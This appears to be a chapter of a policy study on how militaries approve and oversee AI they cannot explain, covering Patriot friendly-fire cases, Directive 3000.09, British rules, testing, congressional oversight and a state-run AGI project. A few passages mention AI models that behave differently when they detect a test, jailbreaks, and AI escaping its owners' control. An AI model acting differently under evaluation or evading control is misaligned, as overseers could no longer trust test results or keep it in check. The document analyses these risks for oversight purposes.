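Some philosophers ask why a model should have to meet a higher standard than military officers, whom generals trust without being able to read their brains. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argued in 2019 that demands for transparency in algorithms often reflect a double standard. A 1977 study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gives them some support. Shoppers asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the one on the far right. They gave reasons such as the quality of the knit, and none mentioned the position. Their explanations were no more reliable than Claude's account of its arithmetic. Institutions are hard to explain too. Hartinger's investigators could not say how a simulation had reached NORAD's screens.

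One reply is that people have long experience of one another. A supervisor knows that a tired sentry misses things and that a frightened one may fire too soon, and can plan for both. A model may solve a problem that an expert cannot and then fail at something a recruit would get right, so its successes are weaker evidence than a person's of what it will do next.

People also tend to fail separately. Suppose 1,000 officers each have a different blind spot that affects one case in 100, while 1,000 copies of a model all share a single blind spot of the same size. On an ordinary day, both groups might make the same number of mistakes. But an enemy who discovers the model's blind spot can make every copy fail at once. An officer also has a conscience and can lose a career or go to prison, but nobody has found a comparable way to punish a model.

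States have never trusted people as completely as the objection suggests. They vet officers for years and require two of them to turn the launch keys, and vetting still sometimes clears spies such as Klaus Fuchs. In some ways a model is easier to examine than a person, because testers can copy it, put it through the same simulated crisis 1,000 times with small changes, and look at its internal activity while it answers.

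The comparison with people is therefore a good argument against requiring a complete explanation before a state uses a model at all, since no officer could give one either. But it doesn't justify giving a model an officer's authority. The officer earned that authority through a record in similar work, under checks suited to human weaknesses, and a model would need evidence and checks suited to its own weaknesses.

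## Approval for use: how armed forces clear a system they cannot explain

Armed forces approve most equipment based on evidence of what it does. An army buying a truck checks that it starts in the cold, but doesn't expect the drivers to understand the chemistry of the battery. The procedure for weapons is longer and more formal.

### The standard route

Suppose an army wants a gun that shoots down small drones. It first writes requirements, such as hitting nine out of ten drones within two kilometres. In developmental tests, engineers check on a range whether the gun meets them. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use it at night and in the rain, with an opponent jamming their radios and friendly helicopters overhead. Officials who approve the gun may attach limits, such as keeping it away from airports. The soldiers then train on it, and the army records faults so it can correct them.

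In 1983 Congress set up an independent Pentagon office to oversee operational tests because it did not trust the armed services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. The office and its head are both called DOT&E, for Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. In an annual report, DOT&E (2005) says its central question is to what extent a unit equipped with a system can accomplish its missions. A gun that hits nine drones in ten could still fail by that standard if soldiers needed twenty minutes to reload it.

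John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, criticises the order of these steps in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He calls it an "irreversible waterfall" because information flows only from each stage to the next. Most of the serious evaluation comes when the system is nearly finished, and by then there is rarely time or money to redesign it.

The standard route also assumes that the system in the field is the one the testers examined, and that the tests resembled real use. Both assumptions are fairly safe for a gun but much less safe for a commercial AI model, which the developer replaces within months and which users apply to tasks no tester thought of. The same assumptions had already failed for an older kind of automation, in which engineers wrote the rules themselves.

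### Two friendly aircraft

The US Army first fielded Patriot, an air-defence system, in 1984. A radar tracks objects in the sky, a computer classifies them, and soldiers supervise from a control station. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

According to Hawley, engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, so the army's first instructions told crews not to use automatic mode. But crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage each step. The army left the war very confident in it.

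On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reports that Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles available around the world, not on those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's flight path met them.

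The crew saw a symbol showing an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. MIT Technology Review describes the displays as icons that represent the computers' conclusions, so operators saw little of the evidence behind them. They had one independent check, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, but the Tornado did not answer. Its transponder had probably lost power, and nothing in the cockpit warned the airmen.

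All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The soldiers had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They fired, and both airmen died. American investigators found that the soldiers had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

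Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Hawley's account, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found an American F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

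The army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer because he could have stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged him with hindsight. Either way, the second look depended on the officer remembering, under pressure, what "ready" would do in automatic mode.

### What the inquiries concluded

American Patriot units fired at nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft during the war. None of the Iraqi missiles did any damage, so the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. But it also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

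That ratio makes even a very accurate classifier's alarms unreliable. If Patriot had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. A crew that had learned to trust a system with 99.99 per cent accuracy would not have expected so many false alarms.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had already revealed this fault, showing that Patriot misclassified objects. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the finding was never included in the crews' training. Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

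Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an army briefing which found that operators had lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft after twelve years of training mainly against ballistic missiles. The British inquiry considered the crew fully trained, but said the training was in recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. Both findings can be true, because a crew can complete its training without having practised for the situation it meets.

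The inquiries recommended changes to the aircraft, the batteries and the links between them:

- The British board wanted research into how the Tornado's transponder failed and closer coordination of airspace. The commander who reviewed its report added a check of every aircraft's transponder after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure.
- The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to repair the encrypted identification system, which had also performed poorly in exercises, and to share radar information among air-defence units. It also wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.
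- Hawley's team wanted more expert crews and a fresh look at which decisions the computer should make.

More human control also has drawbacks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to ask before a ballistic missile hits, so Hawley thinks the rule took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, there were no more missiles to intercept.

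Hawley also doubts that people can supervise such systems reliably. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for his study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley accepts that automation may be the only option in a mass missile attack, but he concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

The army changed its training and added more checks on decisions to fire. DOT&E reported in 2005 that testers needed simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still happened in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

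### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on weapons that choose their own targets is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets on its own, even if an operator can override it.

Such a weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before the weapon enters service they must verify, among other things, that:

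- commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
- testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do;
- trained operators can readily understand the controls and switch functions off;
- engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in an unintended way;
- somebody is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail;
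- lawyers have reviewed it.

Nobody has defined the "appropriate" level of human judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation.

The directive also requires technology that is "explainable by relevant personnel", but it sets no test for this. An engineer might be able to explain how a team trained a neural network and on which photographs, but not why the network mistook a particular van for a rocket launcher. The requirement is easy to meet if the first explanation is enough, but if officials insisted on the second, they would have to reject most weapons that use large neural networks.

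The rules on changes are more exact. If a new algorithm, mission or environment takes a weapon substantially outside its original approval, the officials must review it again. Testers must also check that software updates have not weakened critical safety features, and DOT&E can order extra tests for each new "operating state". Testing by operating state suits a missile battery with a few modes that engineers can list. Testers would have difficulty identifying new states in a large language model because no such list exists for it.

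Many systems don't need the senior review. The examples below follow the directive's text, though the department's lawyers might classify some of them differently.

| System | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds | Yes, twice |
| A supervised battery that automatically shoots down missiles attacking a staffed base | No |
| A drone that attacks only the vehicle an operator selected | No |
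| A jammer that automatically disables drones without destroying them | No |
| Software that chooses which computer networks to attack | No, the directive excludes cyber capabilities |
| A language model that suggests targets to a staff officer | Probably not, unless it forms part of a weapon system |

A Patriot battery defending a base would fall in the second row. The exemption makes sense because people cannot approve every shot during a missile attack, but it covers the type of weapon that killed three allied airmen. Exempt systems must still go through ordinary testing and legal review.

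How a unit sets up a weapon can also decide which rules apply. Anduril, an American defence company, makes Altius drones, which could carry out a whole attack alone. According to Just Security, operators reportedly have to approve each strike, so the drones count as semi-autonomous. A commander who removed that step would make them autonomous weapons without changing the hardware, and would need the senior approval.

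The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the department to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also notes that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones too. An official told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version was "not a major policy change" and prohibited no particular weapon. The directive is therefore mainly a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, and officials could lawfully approve almost any of them.

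In a memorandum published in June 2026, the White House told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed by late September, and no revised text is known to have appeared. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the military revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, and it warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. However, the Patriot crews were also involved, and they found monitoring the hardest part of the job.

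### The British rules

Britain's rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, whose main directive the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers defence AI in general, including models that are not part of a weapon, such as those that plan supply routes or suggest targets. It applies from the first plans for a system until its retirement, and requires the main defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

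The publication puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. One requires that the relevant people appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and that designers give them the means to do so. In the 2022 policy, the ministry also acknowledged that complete transparency about every system's workings was neither desirable nor practicable, so Britain does not require a full explanation either. The publication has the advantage of covering more than the American directive, but the word "appropriately" leaves British officials with much the same discretion.

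### Would explanations help?

Between 2017 and 2021, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a programme on explainable AI. Eleven teams built systems that gave reasons for their decisions, for example by highlighting the parts of a photograph that had most influenced a classification. They also tested whether the reasons helped users.

In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and other managers of the programme reported that people preferred a system that explained itself but did not always perform better with it. Explanations improved their work only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and an explanation that took much effort to read could make them do worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. One team found that users' trust rose further if they could advise the system as well as receive its reasons.

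A study outside the programme, also from 2021, was less encouraging. Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI recommendations on several tasks, with and without explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. The studies used different tasks and displays, so neither result establishes how a soldier would react. But they do show that an army has to measure whether an explanation leads users to reject more of the wrong answers, because increased trust alone is not a sign that the explanation is working.

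The Tornado case also suggests that an accurate explanation may not prevent a mistake. The computer could have correctly reported that the object was descending towards the battery, matched the flight profile of an anti-radiation missile and had not answered the identification signal, but this might have made the crew more willing to fire. They needed information that the computer did not have, such as the fact that British aircraft were due back at the base.

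DARPA collected the teams' software in a public toolkit. In 2022 it began another programme, In the Moment, which studied when people should trust an algorithm with decisions such as which casualties to treat first. Most of the explanation tools were designed for systems smaller than today's frontier models. Researchers who try to explain frontier models now work mainly on interpretability.

### The argument from medicine

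General anaesthetics work, although scientists do not fully agree on how. The same was true of aspirin before 1971. The American drug regulator requires evidence that a medicine is safe and effective, but does not require the maker to know how it works. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medical AI should likewise be judged on proven accuracy rather than on whether its workings can be explained.

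Medicine also shows how a convincing explanation can mislead. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were associated with sudden death. In 1989, a large trial found that patients given either of two such drugs were more likely to die than those given a placebo. An army could make the same kind of mistake if it trusted an engineer's account of a targeting system and skipped the trials.

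A medicine stays the same after it passes its trials, but an AI system can be updated and would then need new tests. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, whereas patients in a drug trial have no reason to hide how they would respond outside it. Good test results may therefore not show how a model will behave in use.

The comparison is weakest when there is an enemy, because an enemy can deliberately look for a system's weaknesses. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic, but they do not do so deliberately. Suppose tests show that a model misses one missile launcher in 100 when it searches aerial photographs. If the enemy captures a copy and discovers that a certain pattern of netting hides a launcher, he can put that netting on all of them. The model might then miss nearly every one, even though the test result was correct for the launchers in the test.

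Armies can have their own specialists play the enemy and look for such tricks, and Directive 3000.09 requires tests against "adaptive adversaries". Such testing finds some weaknesses but cannot prove that none are left. An air force may also never find out who was in a building it bombed, which makes results harder to check in war than in a hospital, where staff usually learn whether a patient recovered.

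Testing can replace explanation when a task is stable and nobody is trying to make the system fail, as when a model predicts which helicopter parts will wear out. A good test record is still necessary when an enemy can influence the model's inputs, but it justifies much less trust.

### The pace of approval in 2026

Armed forces that rely on tests because they cannot get explanations need more capacity to test, but the Pentagon has reduced its own. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and the change would save more than $300 million a year. But some duplication was deliberate, because Congress wanted somebody other than the services to check the results. Directive 3000.09 also relies on the office to set standards for testing autonomous weapons and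 to decide which changes need new tests.

In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth told the department to make the latest models available within 30 days of their public release. The strategy also created a board that could waive internal rules that slowed AI projects, but not requirements set by Congress. It treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfect models.

An unnamed official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer said the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. That is enough time to run thousands of automated tests and compare the results with the previous version's, but not for an operational test in which soldiers use a system for weeks under realistic conditions. The official did not describe what the department tested, and Google may have given it the model earlier, so the claim does not prove that anyone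 skipped a step.

Such speed is easier to defend for office work, where a bad answer usually wastes time. GenAI.mil had 1.3 million users after five months, according to MPost's *US War Department Partners With SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, And Other AI Firms*. By May, users had entered tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. No testing could cover every task that so many people bring to the platform, so its safety depends on limiting the data users enter and on users checking the answers.

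Those limits are weakest when ordinary work gradually becomes operational. An officer may start by asking a model to shorten reports, then to rank them by urgency, and later to pick the three buildings that most deserve attention. No single step looks like the introduction of a new weapon, so the department may not require a new approval for any of them. Approving each use of a model, rather than the model as a whole, would help the department notice the change.

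The department's rules for software come close to this. Under instructions that took effect on 8 September, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must review it at least roughly as rigorously as human code, have a person approve changes that affect security or safety, and record which models and versions they used. Nobody has to explain the model, because reviewers can inspect the code before anyone runs it. The method would not work for a model that controls a gun, because its output takes effect at once.

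Hegseth has told officials to treat delay in approving counter-drone weapons as a risk in itself. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September that allows interim approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and requires officials to reuse other agencies' test results for the same threat. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued the corrected copy in November. The reasoning is fair, because soldiers can die while a useful weapon awaits approval. But results from tests over an empty desert may not apply beside a busy airport, even if the drones are the same.

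The department also plans to use combat as evidence. In a letter of 19 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the leaders of its autonomous warfare project wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems it expanded. Combat is the most realistic test, but people may die when a system fails. Combat also produces few cases of any one kind, so a system could do well for months before a situation exposed its fault.

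The Senate's draft defence bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command's testers would know the technology well, but they would work for the organisation that wanted to field it. Congress created DOT&E to check on such testers, and the office would have to do so with about half its former staff.

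## Oversight, and the case for and against a single state-run project

Oversight, in the strict sense, is the power of someone outside the chain of command to learn what a government holds and to stop its use. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, falls outside this definition because it works for the defence secretary, although it sends its reports to Congress. Some outsiders have only one of the two powers. A senator may learn about a secret model but have no power to stop its use, while a judge who could forbid a use can't act unless someone brings a case.

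### Three ways to inform a legislature

The Manhattan Project at first spent money that Congress had approved under vague army headings. By February 1944 the sums were too large to hide. The war secretary, Henry Stimson, and two colleagues told the Speaker of the House and House leaders of both parties about the project, and a few senators were told in June. The leaders agreed to approve the money without debate, so most of their colleagues voted for a $2 billion project without knowing it existed. Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, noticed unexplained spending and threatened to raise it in the House. He kept quiet after the army took him and four other members of the appropriations committee to see the project's site at Oak Ridge in May 1945.

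These men could have stopped the project by refusing the money, but they had agreed not to ask questions that might have given them a reason to refuse. Britain's Parliament knew even less about the British bomb. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was surprised to find that the previous government had spent nearly £100 million on atomic work without telling Parliament.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house of Congress. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and from 1954 the Defense Department had the same duty. Unlike other joint committees, it could write bills for both houses. It also had staff with security clearances who could spend years learning the subject.

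The committee's best-known success concerned American warheads in Europe. In late 1960 some of its members toured NATO bases with a scientist from Los Alamos. At one base they found German aircraft on alert with American bombs attached, guarded by a single young American with a rifle. They reported this to President Kennedy in February 1961, and in 1962 he ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe. The visitors had the authority to enter the base, brought an expert, and could embarrass the people who had let the situation develop.

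Critics thought the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was too close to the programme it oversaw. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal described it as so powerful that it made atomic policy jointly with the executive. Its chairman Brien McMahon had pressed President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and the committee often wanted more reactors than the Atomic Energy Commission had asked for. Several leading members came from states with large atomic laboratories or plants. The committee did hold public hearings on fallout in 1957, which gave ordinary Americans much of what they knew about the subject. But by the 1970s critics of nuclear power saw the committee as the technology's chief promoter in Congress, which abolished it in 1977.

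Telling more people also made secrets harder to protect. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret document about the hydrogen bomb on a night train to Washington. It was an extract from a history that the committee's staff had written.

Today the president can limit notice of a covert action to eight legislators: the party leaders in each house and the senior members of both parties on the intelligence committees. The defence secretary can restrict reports on the few most closely guarded special access programmes to senior members of the defence committees. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller attended a restricted briefing of this kind on the NSA's warrantless surveillance. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney, he said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or counsel. He put a copy in a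 safe, and the programme continued.

| Arrangement | Who learned of the programme | Could they consult experts? | How they could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944–45 | A handful of leaders, later a few more | No | By refusing money they had agreed not to question |
| Joint Committee, 1946–77 | Eighteen members and their staff | Yes | By writing laws and, increasingly, approving budgets |
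| Restricted briefings today | Often eight people or fewer | Rarely | By persuading the president, or by fighting a budget without saying why |

Rockefeller's complaint would apply even more to AI. A legislator can understand that the government is reading e-mails without a warrant, but she would need test results and someone to interpret them to judge whether a model's refusals are reliable. No public record shows whether Congress has received a restricted briefing about a military AI model.

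### What exists for AI in late 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is one page long. Its signatories are Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* The law firm Crowell & Moring describes four layers of control that the companies promised to set up:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
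- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix them if they do not;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports of the team and the auditor.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. An auditor might well have found the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring before July. But the promise has no legal force, and the four layers include no duty to report to Congress. The auditors will examine how a developer controls its models, so they will learn little about what an army does with a copy on a classified network. Four of the eight companies with agreements for classified networks (Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection) have not signed.

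President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His deputies are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, and that David Sacks, the previous AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside participants. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

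The Force has 120 days to produce its report. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, counts them from 15 October, when the members met and adopted a charter. The report would then be due on 12 February 2027, or on 1 February if the 120 days are counted from Trump's announcement.

At that meeting the members commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers and set up three committees. Michael leads the committee on incidents, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure and Ferguson the one on law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael's committee is to design a way for companies to warn the government early about breaches and jailbreaks. Clayton and the National Cyber Director lead a group on carrying out the Accord. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account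 in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, although the charter reportedly includes the question of whether companies should have a legal duty to report incidents.

In November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will coordinate prosecutions involving AI and deal with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. By early December the visible results were committees, a commissioned study and the agreement on auditors, and the Force had not published any findings.

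The Force may improve coordination, and a working early-warning system would be valuable. But it cannot oversee military AI in the strict sense, because all its leaders serve the president who commands the armed forces. Michael's position is particularly awkward because he would receive reports of failures by companies that supply his own department, and he wrote the memorandum that called one of them a danger.

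Congress has passed the security provisions in the 2026 defence act and the policy statement on nuclear command, but no general law on frontier models. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. On 2 December, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive legislation.

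The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These companies would have to report incidents and submit to independent audits. If a model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also describes Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

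Under either bill, companies would no longer decide alone whether to stop training, as they did in 2026. But both bills would give the emergency power to a member of the president's cabinet. A commerce secretary might stop a reckless company but is unlikely to stop the Pentagon from using a model when the president wants it used.

Senators Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján asked for a new committee on AI in September. Luján's version would hold hearings and make recommendations, and would "complement, not displace" existing committees (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Chris Van Hollen proposed a bipartisan joint committee as part of his campaign to lead the Senate's Democrats (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He lost on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position on the idea. In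 the House, some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

A committee without the power to write bills would be much weaker than the one Congress abolished in 1977. Its members could still become experts, which is hard for the eight people at a restricted briefing. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told the Associated Press that taking AI away from committees like his "makes no sense" (carried by WFTV as *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). He has a point about the risk of starting again, since his staff already know the subject. But military models also concern the armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees, and each may see only part of a programme.

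The incoming Democratic majorities have promised to examine Pentagon contracts closely, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). They may find it harder to get documents. Trump has directed federal contractors to notify and coordinate with the White House when Congress asks about their government work, according to a notice in Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

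### The proposal for one project

Some people think outside supervision of several companies can never be enough, and that the state should build the most advanced AI itself. In a state-run project, a government directs development and holds the results.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant systems that match or surpass people at every mental task. It wanted Congress to fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the project's supplies the highest priority rating. The commission did not specify who would hold the weights, so despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, its recommendation could describe a very large purchasing programme.

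Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more detailed forecast in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the American government to be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because officials would not let start-ups control a technology that could decide wars. He imagined that the companies would keep their names but work under government direction, much as aircraft makers work for the Pentagon, and that the core researchers would work in a secure facility. No such project was publicly known by December 2026, although his deadline had not passed. His broader expectation that national security officials would become deeply involved has proved fairly accurate. The June order on covered models and the directive against Anthropic both came within two years of his essay.

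Governments can also direct AI development without taking it over. In November 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission, which combines the national laboratories' computers and data to build scientific AI. In the order, he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission does not replace the AI companies or take their model weights.

The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The administration put that money in a separate package, which needed its own vote and had not passed by mid-November. Infrastructure on that scale would let the military hold and run many models without a cloud company, but would not by itself provide the people or methods to train better ones.

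### Whether only a state can do it safely

The security argument for a single state-run project is that companies cannot reach SL5, the highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable states. Only a government can investigate staff in depth, use secret intelligence about foreign hackers and defend a building with troops. A single project would also give thieves fewer targets. If five companies each had a 10 per cent chance a year of losing their weights, the chance that at least one would lose them would be 41 per cent. A single state project would be safer even if its risk were 30 per cent.

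In some ways, the calculation makes a state project look safer than it is. A thief who robs the weakest of five companies may get an inferior model, and a single project would attract every serious spy service. Governments also lose their secrets. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA, the best-protected agency in the field. Attackers used one of them in the WannaCry outbreak of May 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England. Hacking tools are a closer comparison to model weights than bombs are, because tools and weights are both files.

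The security argument is good evidence that companies need state help, but the state can help without taking ownership. The NSA can advise a company, and a law could require the company to meet a standard and let inspectors in. Supporters of a single project have to show that these measures would fail or take longer than moving everyone to a new facility.

Their argument about caution is stronger. Companies that compete for customers lose money when they delay, and if they agree to delay together they may face lawsuits. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. A single project would have no domestic rival and no quarterly results to report. Aschenbrenner hopes it could build a lead over other countries and use part of that lead for work on safety.

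But a project founded to win a race may not slow down when it gets ahead. The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear of a German bomb. In late 1944 Allied investigators in Strasbourg found documents showing that Germany was nowhere near building one, yet the project continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos once he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, and he is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. By then the project had Japan as an enemy, a large staff, and $2 billion in spending to justify. An AI project with a foreign competitor would have similar reasons to continue. OpenAI, by contrast, halted its training twice in 2026 even though its competitors did not.

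Supporters also argue that decisions of this importance belong to elected leaders. Voters neither choose nor can remove a company's chief executive, even one who controls a model that could decide a war. This is the most persuasive reason for a public project, and it goes back to the 1946 Act. Its strength depends on how much elected officials know about the project. Truman was an elected vice president, yet he knew almost nothing about the bomb when he became president. If the president and a few aides controlled a secret project, its democratic legitimacy would rest on an election every four years in which voters did not know the project existed. A project overseen by something like the Joint Committee would have a much stronger claim to legitimacy.

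### Rivals, errors and talent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be dangerously provocative. Its data centres would be too large to hide, and China could reasonably fear that the winner could dominate it permanently. China might therefore sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the worst case, strike the data centres. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the case for racing contradicts itself, because a technology powerful enough to justify a race is also powerful enough to make rivals attack and to escape its owners' control.

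One answer to the concern that a state-run project would alarm China is that private American laboratories already do. A government that ran the work could also make promises about it. When Trump and Xi discussed AI in 2026, Trump could not commit American companies to limits that no law imposed. A single project would be easier to negotiate over and perhaps easier to inspect. But a military project in a guarded facility signals hostile intentions more clearly than a company that sells chatbots, so the benefit for negotiations depends on opening talks before or soon after founding the project.

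Secrecy would also hide mistakes. Outsiders such as Hugging Face and Transluce, who caught two of the failures of 2026, would have no access to a classified project's records. A victim would still notice an intrusion. Researchers could not publish surprising results like the one that led others to look for a "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o. Critics with security clearances can make up for some of this. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to examine safety at the nuclear weapons plants, which had largely policed themselves for years. The board can inspect secret sites and publish recommendations, but the energy secretary may reject them if he explains why.

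Hiring contractors could partly answer the objection that governments lack the skill to build frontier models. In the Manhattan Project, the army relied on the chemical company DuPont to build and operate the plutonium reactors in Washington State, and on the University of California to manage Los Alamos. A modern project could do the same and avoid federal salary limits, which are far below what AI companies pay.

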